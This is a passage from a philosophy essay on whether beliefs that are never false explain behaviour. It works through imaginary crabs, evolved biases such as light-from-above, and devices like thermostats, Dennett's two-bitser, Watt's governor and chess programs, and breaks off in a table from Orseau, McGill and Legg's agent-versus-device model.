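| Tide | S | What the crab does | The supposed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | On, as usual | Comes out | True |
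| In | The experimenter turns it off | Stays in its crevice | Absent |
| Out | Off, as usual | Stays in its crevice | Absent |
| Out | The experimenter turns it on | Comes out | False |

The crab responds to S rather than to the tide. Nobody could see this on the shore, because S and the tide always go together there. According to Curry, Woodward requires only that the manipulation be possible in the widest sense, even if nobody could carry it out. So an explanation of what happens within a range of circumstances can depend on what would happen outside it. This undermines the weaker claim that the gull's belief is redundant as long as the gull stays on Earth.

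The second row, where the supposed belief is missing rather than false, is enough to prove that S makes a difference. The method would therefore work even for a belief that could be absent but not false.

To find out whether the *content* of S makes a difference, however, we would have to change the content and nothing else in the crab. Suppose someone breeds the crabs for many generations in a tank that a pump floods twice a day. On a theory that ties content to a state's history, S may come to mean "the tank is full". Yet if the descendants have the same nerves, they move as their ancestors did. Ramsey notes that this difficulty affects any theory that bases content on history or on relations to the outside world, because neither seems able to influence what a state in the head does now.

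Dretske looked for the influence in the past. He distinguished the event that triggers a movement from its structuring cause, which explains why the trigger has that effect. A rise in pressure explains why the crab comes out now, while S came to control its legs because S indicated that the tide was in. On this account, the connection between S and the tide explains something even if it has never failed. But Ramsey thinks Dretske asks the right question and answers it with conditions that have nothing to do with representing. It is also already a functional fact that S gained control of the legs because it occurred only at high tide.

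### Explaining success and failure

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea gives content a different explanatory role: an accurate representation explains why an organism succeeds, and an inaccurate one why it fails. Papineau's example of the lobster fisherman illustrated the same idea for human belief, but Shea also applies it to states inside the brain that nobody would call beliefs.

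In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) quote Shea's doubt that our intuitions about the content of such states are reliable at all. Shea disagrees here with Ramsey, who tests a supposed representation against our ordinary understanding of what representations do. Ramsey could say that a state which explains success without doing anything recognisably representational is like the doctor's viruses. Shea would have to answer that explaining success and failure through accuracy *is* recognisably representational.

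An example from Pain and Mann makes that answer attractive. You wake at night, see a sinister figure in the corner and turn on the light, and the figure is a pile of clothes on a chair. They use the example to illustrate predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its models of the world. Taking the clothes for a figure explains why you reached for the light, and being mistaken explains why what you saw next didn't fit your brain's first hypothesis and it had to settle on another.

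For the crab this kind of explanation has nothing to contrast. Compare it with a second crab that sometimes comes out at low tide:

| | Times it comes out | Finds food when the tide is in | Finds food when the tide is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab that sometimes errs | 100 | 56 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Crab that never errs | 100 | 70 of 100 | No such cases |

The second crab succeeds 70% of the time when its state is accurate and never when it is inaccurate, so the accuracy of its state helps explain why it eats on some occasions and goes hungry on others. The crab that never errs eats 70 times and goes hungry 30 times, perhaps because another crab had eaten the mussels. Its state is accurate on all 100 occasions, so accuracy can't distinguish its successes from its failures.

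A defender of Shea's approach can appeal to the experimenter again. If she turned S on at low tide, the crab would come out, find nothing and begin to dry up. The crab would fail if S were inaccurate, so S's accuracy is part of why it succeeds when the tide is in. This reply works if S has never been inaccurate but could be. It fails if an interpreter gives S the safe content "the tide is in or someone is stimulating the nerve", for the same reason as with the frog's "a fly or a pellet".

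A necessary truth couldn't have been false, so the contrast has to come from comparing people who believe different things about it. Owen's false belief about 17 explains why he tries to arrange the chairs in equal rows and fails, while Ruth's true belief explains why she doesn't try.

### If beliefs were never inner causes

All these replies look for beliefs among the causes of behaviour, or at least for something that beliefs add to those causes. Some philosophers think this is the wrong place to look. Curry argues that there is no good evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs as parts of a mechanism that produces behaviour. He borrows Ned Hall's distinction between what produces an event and what the event depends on. In Curry's example, his niece freely confesses a wrongdoing to her mother. She wouldn't have confessed if she hadn't believed that her mother loves her unconditionally,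 so the confession depends on the belief. But we can say this, and fit the confession into a wider pattern of trust and affection, without assuming anything about what produced it in her brain.

Curry points out that Davidson regarded beliefs as dispositions, although many philosophers and psychologists credit him with the view that people take beliefs to be inner causes. Davidson held that explanations by belief point indirectly to an event, such as noticing something, that produces the behaviour. On this account, noticing the wet street made Priya reach for her umbrella, and her belief that it was raining was a condition that helped the noticing have that effect.

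In *How Beliefs are like Colors* (2021), Curry separates the beliefs we attribute to one another from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He compares attributed beliefs to colours, which he accepts depend on perceivers as well as surfaces. Surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same, and one surface can look different to different people. For example, about 60% of people see the stripes in a famous photograph of a dress as white and gold, and about 30% see them as blue and black. Curry thinks that beliefs similarly depend on interpreters as well as on believers' dispositions, and that there would be no believers without anyone to attribute beliefs.

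On this view, explaining behaviour by its mechanism doesn't compete with explaining it by a belief. Curry mentions that wood is nutritious for termites but not for humans. A complete chemical account of wood and of termites' digestion could leave out the word "nutritious", but someone who wanted to feed termites would still find the word useful. Likewise, calling a belief attribution redundant could only mean that no interpreter gains anything from it, and interpreters differ in what they gain. A child catching crabs may predict their behaviour well by supposing that they think the tide is in, while a biologist who can measure S doesn't need to.

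According to a summary in Studia Semiotyczne, Krzysztof Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but are not real. They exist because it can be true that someone believes something, just as it can be true that something is a chair. But beliefs, like chairs, don't form a natural kind, a grouping that reflects how nature is organised, so he doesn't count them as real. On his view, a belief attribution states a superficial fact about how someone is disposed to think, act and feel. He could therefore accept that a theory of what causes behaviour doesn't need belief attributions, while denying that this makes any of them false. He does think ordinary people are wrong to assume that beliefs are stored inside us and cause behaviour through their content, and he wants the concept revised.

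His critics dispute both claims. Annemarie Kalis denies that people make this assumption. In her view, someone who says that Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health isn't doing metaphysics. Piotr Kozak argues that beliefs must be real because only they can explain why standards of rationality apply to what we do. A person's belief would then explain something that a mechanism doesn't, since a mechanism can break down but can't be unreasonable. This argument hardly applies to the crab, which nobody would criticise for being irrational.

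Arthur Collins went further and argued that no state inside a believer could be a belief, whether it is physical, functional or a disposition. Stainton (1997), in *The Deflation of Belief States*, sets out his reasoning. If I say "I believe that it snows in Montevideo" and it doesn't, I am wrong about Montevideo. Collins calls this epistemic risk. A report that my brain is in a certain state carries no such risk, because it could be correct whatever the weather in Montevideo. He concluded that the two statements can't be about the same thing. On his revised analysis, "Ruth believes that p" means

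(p, and Ruth is right about p) or (not p, and Ruth is mistaken about p).

When p is "17 is prime", the second half can't be true, which leaves "17 is prime, and Ruth is right about it". This means more than "17 is prime", because Dinah, who left the line blank, isn't right about it. So although Collins treated the risk of error as central to belief, his analysis doesn't make beliefs that cannot be false redundant. He also denied that beliefs are inner states, so no description of Ruth's brain could make them redundant either.

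Stainton objects that the analysis needs an account of what it is to be right or mistaken about something, and that Collins can't give one in terms of belief without circularity. He also gives a counterexample, in which a philosopher called Jason was convinced that Canada had no queen and therefore thought that "The present Queen of Canada lives in Ottawa" was neither true nor false. When Stainton was writing, Canada did have a queen, and she lived in England, so the sentence was false and Jason was mistaken about it. Collins's analysis therefore wrongly implies that Jason believed she lived in Ottawa.

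The argument from epistemic risk doesn't depend on the analysis, so Stainton answers it separately. "I fear that it will snow" plainly describes the speaker's state of mind, but someone who says it usually also commits herself to a view about the weather. Listeners are seldom interested only in her state of mind, so they take her to be telling them about the snow. "I believe that it will snow" can work in the same way even if it reports an inner state. Stainton also quotes John Searle's explanation of why "I believe that" can make an assertion sound hesitant without meaning that the speaker is hesitating. This may partly explain why the redundancy argument's first premise is appealing, since a mathematics teacher who said "I believe that 17 is prime" would seem to allow that she might be wrong. But, as with Alvarez's example of the concert, that suggestion comes from the choice of words and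 isn't evidence about what explains the action.

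## Constant regularities that evolution has built into organisms

The imaginary shore crab needs an inner state that changes as the tide comes in and goes out. But gravity is constant, so a gull would gain nothing by checking for it before dropping each clam. Natural selection can build a constant fact into the way an animal responds, and it is then unclear whether the animal believes that fact or only behaves in a way that suits it.

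### When a fixed response does better

Sober (1994), in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, imagines an organism that sees a tiger and has to decide whether it is dangerous. A learner decides from experience, for instance by checking whether the tiger is wagging its tail. A prejudiced organism believes that the tiger is dangerous whatever it sees. In his chapter *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), Peter Godfrey-Smith asks more generally when an organism should use imperfect information about its surroundings and when it should ignore it and always do the same thing.

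A simple case shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the right response is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, and the usual condition holds a fraction *p* of the time. A fixed animal always gives the response that suits the usual condition, so it averages 10*p*. A flexible animal follows a cue that is right 90% of the time, and using the cue subtracts 1 each time, so it averages 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The last column gives the average with a perfect cue and the same subtraction.

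| How often the usual condition holds | Fixed | Flexible, 90% reliable cue | Flexible, perfect cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 8 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The fixed animal does better than one that follows the imperfect cue when the usual condition holds more than 80% of the time. When the condition always holds, following even a perfect cue wastes effort.

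The threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, use the example of a jellyfish that can protect itself from predators by swimming briskly all the time. A jellyfish that senses predators saves energy when there are none, but it sometimes misses one. In simplified notation, sensing pays when

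W(1 − f)(1 − p) − M·m·p > k.

Here *p* is the probability that a predator is present, *f* and *m* are the rates of false alarms and misses, and *W*, *M* and *k* are the losses from fleeing needlessly, missing a predator and having the sensor. If W = 10, M = 100, k = 1 and both error rates are 0.1, the jellyfish that never stops swimming does better than one with a sensor when predators are present more than about 42% of the time. If predators are always present, the first term is zero and no sensor is worth having.

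Roche and Sober showed with their frogs that selection can favour error-prone states when an animal gains by drawing distinctions. When a condition always holds, the animal has nothing to distinguish, so there is no selective reason for a state that switches on and off with evidence about the condition and could therefore be wrong about it. Selection may still favour a state that is permanently on. Sober describes the prejudiced organism as having a belief, but an organism that merely ran from every tiger would do equally well in the calculation, which depends only on responses.

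Selection can also affect what an animal learns from. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on species whose young are active soon after birth, describes experiments in which Dunlap and Stephens paired a bad taste with a colour or an odour over dozens of generations of fruit flies. How the flies learned depended on how reliable the pairings had been in earlier generations. So animals can inherit a fixed tendency to trust one kind of evidence over another, and then use that evidence to form states that vary.

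### Nozick's self-evident beliefs

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick proposed that constant facts had given our ancestors beliefs as well as responses. Robinson (1996), in *Evolution and Self Evidence*, sets out the proposal before criticising it:

1. Some features of the world stayed the same throughout our ancestors' evolution.
2. Individuals did better if they formed the matching beliefs quickly and kept them when appearances varied.
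3. A belief that seems self-evident is quick to form and hard to shake.
4. So selection may have favoured its seeming self-evident.

Nozick's examples include the principle of induction, the laws of deductive logic, Euclidean geometry, and the existence of other minds and of an external world. If he is right, a belief can make a difference even if nothing has ever contradicted it. Someone who finds it obvious that a hidden leopard is still behind the rock runs sooner than someone who has to work it out. This is a contrast between having a belief and lacking it, as with Ruth and Dinah in the arithmetic class.

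A false belief about geometry could be harmless in constant surroundings, just as the gull's misjudgment of how fast clams fall was. Space is not exactly Euclidean, and Nozick claimed only that Euclid's geometry is close to the truth. The difference is too small to have kept any of our ancestors from finding food or a mate.

Robinson replies that selection favoured *acting* inductively, and that belief in the principle of induction played no part. An animal that repeats what has worked before in similar circumstances will usually do better than one that doesn't. Cats and chimpanzees do this through operant conditioning, in which a successful action becomes more likely in similar circumstances. To believe the principle, they would also have to represent circumstances and actions in general, and the general fact that what succeeded once will probably succeed again. Even if some animal without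 language could represent all that, Robinson sees nothing this would add to its behaviour, so he calls the belief "an afterthought" as far as fitness is concerned.

Robinson makes the same distinction for geometry, using an experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930. Rats learned three routes to food, each longer than the one before, and the two shorter routes shared a final stretch. If a barrier blocked the shortest route before the shared stretch, the rats tried the second. If it blocked the shared stretch, they went straight to the third. Robinson is willing to say that these rats believed the second route was open or closed, but he sees no reason to credit them with the general belief that a barrier at a point common to two routes blocks both.

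A similar point applies to logic and the external world. An infant who sees two toys go into a box and one come out may believe that a toy is left without believing that 2 − 1 = 1. A cat waiting at a hole believes that there may be a mouse inside, but it is odd to say that the cat believes in an external world if it has never considered the question.

Robinson is even more sceptical about an evolved belief that other people are conscious. Anticipating an attack requires only recognising what others are about to do, and nobody can perceive the experiences that might lie behind their behaviour. He thinks we believe this because other people are made very much as we are, and we expect things that are alike in many ways to be alike in other ways too. That expectation may have evolved, but it applies to much more than minds.

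Part of Robinson's case depends on his own theory that beliefs are patterns in the behaviour of whole creatures and do not cause that behaviour. On this theory, selection cannot have favoured beliefs for their effects. A representationalist will reject this, but the rats and the cat are a problem for Nozick on either theory. People sometimes act on general principles, as when a doctor extends a trial because she believes that small samples are misleading. But she learned that at medical school, so her case isn't evidence that selection gave us such beliefs.

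Robinson's distinction also applies to the gull. We may be able to explain its behavior by its expectation that *this* clam will reach the ground, which can be false even on Earth if another gull snatches the clam in mid-air. The general belief that released clams fall would never be false, but we don't need it to explain where the gull looks. The regularity is in how the gull forms its particular expectations, much as the rats' grasp of routes was in how they chose among them.

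### Dretske on innate structure

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. On his account of structuring causes, what a state indicates can explain why that state came to control an animal's movements, but only if the animal learned the connection itself.

One of his examples is a moth that takes evasive action when it hears a bat. A state of the moth's auditory system indicates that a bat is near and causes the moth to swerve. But the moth inherited this connection, and it would swerve in the same way even if the state had never indicated a bat in its own lifetime. What such states indicated in its ancestors explains why moths with this wiring survived, but this particular moth is wired that way because of its genes.

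Sober illustrates the step from ancestors to individuals with a school that admits to a certain room only children who can read at a given level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam can read because someone taught him. Dretske thought that, similarly, selection explains which moths there are but not how any particular moth came to be as it is.

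Learning is different. Suppose a rat hears a tone before each meal and begins to run to the trough when the tone sounds. The rat's inner response to the tone came to control its running because, in this rat's own life, the response indicated food. Dretske concluded that what a state indicates can explain an individual's behaviour only if the state came to control that behaviour in this way, and that genuine beliefs therefore depend on learning.

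In 1988 Karen Neander objected to the step from ancestors to individuals. She argued that selection does more than sort existing moths. By preserving small improvements in hearing, it made further improvements likely that would otherwise have been extremely improbable. If so, selection is part of the reason this moth has such an elaborate circuit. The schoolroom is a poor comparison, because admitting good readers to a room doesn't make better readers more likely to be born.

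Learning probably doesn't escape the difficulty either. Once the rat has learned to run at the tone, it will run at the next one even if the experimenter has emptied the trough for good. The past link between tone and food explains the rat's wiring, but whether today's tone indicates food makes no difference to today's run. Dretske can reply that the past link was at least part of the rat's own history. Whether that matters depends on why an explanation should have to stay within one lifetime.

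Even if Dretske is right, his argument, like Kim's, does not depend on whether a state is ever wrong. It also does not apply to a learned belief that has never been false, such as a toddler's belief that a dropped spoon falls.

### The assumption that light comes from above

Experimenters can test some of these claims in vision by changing the conditions that a built-in assumption suits. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same pattern of light and shade. Mazzilli and Schofield's *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases* includes a photograph of a dent, lit from below, that looks like a bump. Without other evidence about the lighting, people tend to interpret such patterns as if the light were overhead.

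Wayne Hershberger asked in 1970 whether chickens have to learn that light comes from above. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017) reports that he reared chickens in cages lit from below and found that they still behaved as though light came from above. He concluded that the assumption was probably innate. The light in those cages could not explain the birds' behaviour, because it came from the opposite direction. Their inherited wiring could explain it, whether or not that wiring amounts to an assumption.

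Human vision is less rigid. Adams, Graf and Ernst reported in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004) that people's assumption about where light comes from shifts when they can touch what they see. They described their method in *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004). Observers looked with one eye at shaded discs in many orientations and said whether each was convex or concave, which revealed where they assumed the light was. They then touched the discs through a device that made them feel convex or concave as if the light had moved 30° to one side. When they later judged the discs by sight alone, the assumed light had moved slightly in the trained direction. Their judgements of how light or dark a surface was in another task also changed.

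A follow-up experiment shows what drives the change. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, first asked each observer for 192 judgements by sight, eight at each of 24 orientations. The observers then trained in blocks of 112 trials, with feedback again shifted by 30° to one side:

| Feedback during training | Observers | Effect on later judgements by sight |
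|---|---|---|
| Touch, after a first guess by sight | 11 | Clear shift from the first day |
| Touch, with depth visible to both eyes throughout | 11 | No significant shift on the first day, little on the second |
| Depth visible to both eyes, but only after a first guess | 10 | Clear shift, as large as with touch |

The observers in the middle row learned the least, even though they had the most information. They could see each disc's real shape from the start, so they never had to correct their first impression. The others saw a bump, then found that it was a dent. This "oops" factor, as the researchers call it, seems to have made them revise the assumption. The shift was still there several days later, although the observers had spent those days in ordinary light.

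If the visual system revises an assumption only when it leads to mistakes, an assumption that never does will stay the same, however easily it could change. Its staying the same in normal surroundings therefore doesn't show that it is a rigid reflex. To find out, we would have to make it fail and see whether it changed.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary experience affects the assumption too. Colombo cites a study of children aged 4 to 12 in which the younger children were influenced more by a preference for seeing things as convex, and the light-from-above assumption gained influence only later. The researchers suggest that light has no constant direction relative to a child's body until the child can walk. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* compared novices with experts who had long worked with aerial photographs lit from below.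 The experts had a weaker bias towards overhead light, and some had the opposite bias. However, the groups were small, and the difference only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

Unlike gravity, the rule that light comes from above has many exceptions. Todd (2004) says that overhead lighting is only statistically more common, and questions how far the textbook explanation of shape from shading is right. But the exceptions don't make the assumption false if its content is that light *usually* comes from above. Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill, in *Where is the light?*, estimated that each observer gives some weight to every possible direction, with the most weight on light from above and to the left. When someone mistakes the photographed dent for a bump, her perception is false even though the general assumption is still true.

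The assumption that light comes from above is usually true, but it can produce false perceptions, and these are evidence that the observer makes the assumption. The fact that light usually comes from above can't replace the assumption in the explanation, because that fact also holds for an expert who correctly sees a photograph that others misperceive. In Hershberger's chicken cages, light always came from below, so the assumption would have been false for the chickens even as a generalization.

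### Wiring or representation

Psychologists often describe this behaviour with Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior, stated as a probability, with the evidence. In the model that Adams, Kerrigan and Graf used, the odds that an observer will call a disc convex are the probability of light from the disc's bright side divided by the probability of light from the opposite side. With the bell-shaped prior they chose, this comes to

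odds = e^(2κ cos d),

where *d* is the angle between the disc's bright side and the assumed direction of the light, and κ measures how sharply the prior peaks. If κ = 1 and d = 80°, the observer says "convex" about 59% of the time. If training moves the assumed light 30° further away, the figure drops to about 34%, and a disc that used to look like a bump now usually looks like a dent.

Nico Orlandi argues in *The Innocent Eye* (2014) that nothing in the visual system means "light usually comes from above". On this view, evolution and experience have wired the system to respond as if light came from above. The resulting percept is a representation, but the system doesn't represent the assumption behind it. Similarly, a camel's broad foot suits soft sand without containing any claim about sand.

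Michael Rescorla defends the opposite view, that successful Bayesian explanations give us reason to believe in the priors they use, just as other good scientific theories give us reason to believe in the states they describe. He counts changes such as the shift after touch training as evidence. According to the theory, a different prior should produce a different percept from the same image, and training does produce one. If the prior were only a convenient summary of how people respond, it would be unclear why changing it should have such orderly effects.

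Orlandi's view is compatible with learning, since experience can alter wiring as well as stored assumptions. A better test is whether one state affects many judgements, as S did in the crab. The evidence is mixed:

- Touch training with shapes also changed judgements of lightness, which suggests a shared state.
- According to *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, the light directions that people assume in the two tasks are not correlated. For shape the assumed light was above and to the left, while for lightness it was almost directly overhead.
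- Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that training shifted the assumption in shape judgements but not in a visual search task.

One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that the same experience changes several separate biases. That would favour Orlandi's view, though not decisively, because a system could also represent the direction of light more than once.

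Either way, the *person* need not believe the assumption. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* reports an experiment in which 14 people looked at shaded pictures under a real lamp. Every judgement fitted light from above when the lamp was overhead, but only 48% did when it was below the pictures. Six people's answers followed the lamp, while the others largely went on seeing the shapes as if the light were overhead. If their visual systems represented the light as coming from above, that representation conflicted with what the viewers presumably knew about where the lamp was.

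So if Rescorla is right, he has shown that a representation can explain perception even when its content is true, but not that "she believes that light comes from above" explains what the person sees. The same caution applies to "the chicken believes".

### When the surroundings change

People sometimes change an animal's surroundings without meaning to test anything. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The brown glass is much the same colour as a female's wing cases, and small bumps near the base reflect light in a similar way. The males stayed on the bottles until the researchers removed them.

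Sea turtle hatchlings make what may be a comparable mistake. They leave the nest at night and crawl towards the brighter, lower horizon. On a dark beach this takes them to the sea, but if there are street lamps behind the beach, many crawl inland. Biologists call such a case an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that used to lead animals to a good outcome no longer does after a rapid change in their surroundings.

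Traps show that "never false" meant "never false under the conditions in which the response evolved". *the roots of rationality* argues more generally that every assumption an algorithm relies on is misleading in some environment. Of Nozick's examples, perhaps only the laws of logic are safe from traps. Robinson himself mentions that induction misleads turkeys at Thanksgiving.

We can describe the hatchling's crawl towards the lamp without saying, as a defender of belief attributions may, that it falsely believes the sea lies that way. The hatchling has a state that indicates where the brightest light is, and the state is accurate, since the lamp *is* brighter than the sea. The connection between that state and its flippers used to benefit hatchlings but no longer does. The comparison of fixed and flexible animals fits this description, because it depends only on the benefits of each behaviour,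 not on whether any state is true or false of the beach. If the brightest light marks the sea every night, always crawling towards it brings an average benefit of 10. If lamps mislead the hatchlings on 30% of nights, the average falls to 7, and a flexible hatchling that averaged 8 would now do better.

A loss of fitness also doesn't show by itself that a belief has become false. If other predators ate most of the clams on Jamestown Island, dropping clams might no longer benefit a gull, even though every clam it dropped would still fall. Conversely, an animal can hold a false belief without losing fitness, as our ancestors did when they treated space as Euclidean.

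To choose between the two descriptions, we would need to know what else the state does. If the hatchling represents where the sea is, the sound of surf from another direction should be able to change its course, and reaching a lamp on dry land should give it evidence that it was wrong. If it only tends to approach light, neither should matter unless it triggers some other fixed response. The male beetles' refusal to leave the bottles fits a simple response better than a belief about females, because touching the glass gave them ample opportunity to discover that the bottles weren't females. But a creature can have a false belief and be bad at correcting it. The people in the touch experiment had hundreds of trials to revise their assumption about light, whereas a hatchling that has crawled to a road usually gets no second attempt, so we can't tell from its one journey whether it could have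 learned.

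## Engineered devices that do not err

We can't tell what the hatchling's state means, partly because we don't know what else the state does. We often do know this about a machine's states, because its designer can explain what each part is for and an engineer can alter one part and watch the result. So if a belief attribution still explains something about such a machine, it does more than fill a gap in our knowledge of the mechanism.

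### The thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy maintained that even thermostats have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy credited it with the goal that the room should be OK and with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He did not credit it with beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on.

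According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought that ascribing beliefs was perhaps never logically required, even for people. He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat but admitted that nobody needs to do so to study thermostats.

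He also held that an ascription must distinguish the machine's present state from its other states, from the state it would have in other conditions, or from the states of other machines. This requirement is better than the first premise of the redundancy argument, because the contrast need not be a false belief. A thermostat that never errs can meet it, since its supposed belief changes as the room warms. But the temperature changes at the same moments, so a thermometer would give us the same information.

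The attribution is more useful when something breaks. McCarthy's house once became too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the room was too cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. The system was trying to stop the flow of hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Separating what the thermostat believes from what the system can do about it helps a plumber decide where to look. But "the sensor reads low" and "the valve doesn't close" would help just as much without mentioning beliefs.

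McCarthy also pointed out that the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. Attributing those beliefs is therefore more general than describing one thermostat's parts, but no more general than saying "it turns the heating on when the room is too cold".

John Searle objected in 1980 that a thermostat isn't a candidate for having beliefs. A person's beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and nothing about a thermostat corresponds to these differences. Searle added that a theory of mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which a theory that attributes beliefs to all of them can't do.

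McCarthy refused in advance to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. His own condition for legitimacy makes this refusal hard to defend. If we hear that a guest believes the room is too cold, we expect her to fetch a jumper, close the window or complain, whereas we expect a thermostat with the same belief only to signal the furnace. The ascription carries less information about the thermostat than about the guest, so by McCarthy's standard it is at best partly legitimate.

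### The two-bitser

Daniel Dennett's "two-bitser" is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the detector into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, also put it into Q. If someone ships the machine to Panama, quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 will put it into Q too, because they have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

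Suppose the machine accepts 940 quarter-balboas, 50 American quarters and 10 slugs in Panama. How many of these it accepted by mistake depends on its job.

| Job assigned to the machine | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Accept American quarters | 950 |
| Accept quarter-balboas | 60 |
| Accept either coin | 10 |
| Accept anything of this weight, size and metal | 0 |

The last job makes the machine infallible, just as the content "a fly or a pellet" makes the frog infallible. The machine's owner has a good reason to reject that job, because the owner loses money on slugs.

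Dennett thinks the machine's job depends on why it is in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian soft-drink franchise chose it because it detects quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although someone may soon give it the job of detecting them.

Jerry Fodor considered such cases irrelevant to minds. He agreed with Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality: their states are about things only because people use them in certain ways, whereas our thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett replied that humans differ from the two-bitser only in sophistication. He imagined moving a man called Jones to a planet where other animals look just like horses. Fodor's side holds that there must be a fact about whether Jones now thinks he sees a horse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks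 that we should settle the question as we do for the machine, and that sometimes it has no deeper answer.

For the machine, at least, the dispute does not affect the redundancy argument, because functional facts include what a device was designed or selected to do. "It accepted a coin that its owner installed it to reject" completely describes the mistake and explains why the owner might buy a better detector, without saying that the machine believed anything.

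### The Watt governor

A steam engine that drives machinery has to run at a steady speed even when the load or the steam pressure changes. James Watt's governor achieves this with a spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball on each:

1. If the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outward and upward.
2. A linkage from the arms partly closes the valve that admits steam.
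3. The engine slows, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

At a constant speed the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (l·s²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of each arm and *s* is the spindle's speed in radians per second. For arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34° at 60 revolutions per minute, 53° at 70 and 62° at 80.

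In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted this governor with an imaginary one that works by computation. The imaginary device measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. It has to represent the speed to calculate with it. Van Gelder denied that the arm angle in Watt's governor represents anything. He argued that we can explain the whole device with equations for how angle and speed affect each other, and that calling the angle a representation adds nothing to them. Besides, the angle matches the speed only when the engine has settled. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, and the angle and speed continuously influence each other.

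William Bechtel replied that something is a representation if it stands in for something else and another part of the system uses it as a stand-in. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms, whose angle carries information about the speed in a form that can move the valve. On this view, van Gelder's equations describe how the governor behaves but leave out why it works as a governor.

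The lag is less damaging to Bechtel than it looks, because a representation can be briefly inaccurate. If the load suddenly drops and the engine races, the arms stand for a moment at the angle for the old speed, and the valve is open too wide. However, the equations already predict the lag and the surge of speed it causes. Bechtel's account explains why an engineer who wants a steadier engine would try to make the arms follow the speed more closely, but so does a statement of what the arms are for. The angle also has only one job, and Ramsey would probably call the angle a causal relay. Even if Bechtel is right that the angle represents the speed, it would take much more to show that the governor *believes* the engine is running too fast.

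### The queen that comes out early

In "A Cure for the Common Code", Dennett recalls a programmer complaining that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Although the program contained many explicit representations, none amounted to "I should get my queen out early". Dennett concluded that an attribution can be correct and predictive without matching any single item inside the system.

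The program never compares this supposed belief with anything, so no number of defeats would change it. Attributing the belief still helps because, as McCarthy notes, a difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

Fodor answered in 1987 that a computer may follow a rule that isn't written into it as a sentence, but must explicitly represent whatever its calculations operate on. A chess program, for example, has to represent the positions it compares. If thinking is a sequence of such representations, a thought that never occurs in the sequence can't cause a move. So for Fodor, "it thinks it should get its queen out early" describes how the program plays without identifying one of the thoughts that make it play that way.

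Two chess programs could both usually move the queen within the first five moves, but for different reasons. One adds a bonus to its score for doing so. The other adds points for every square its pieces can reach, and an early queen move usually adds the most. The programmer's remark lets us predict both programs equally well in ordinary games. But in an opening where moving the queen would reduce the number of squares within reach, only the program with the bonus still moves it. The remark is therefore reliable for the other program only within a range of positions. "It tends to bring its queen out early" has the same limits and doesn't mention belief, so an opponent who only wants to win could use either.

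### Comparing agents with devices by probability

These four cases depend on judgements about which description is more useful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* if they state directly how its outputs depend on its inputs, and as an *agent* if they state a goal and derive the outputs from it. Each family of models gives some probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. If these probabilities are *D* for the device models and *A* for the agent models, and the observer starts with no preference between them, then

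P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depends on the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. In the agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons but may make mistakes. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of *D* and *A*, so a lower score means a better fit.

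| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
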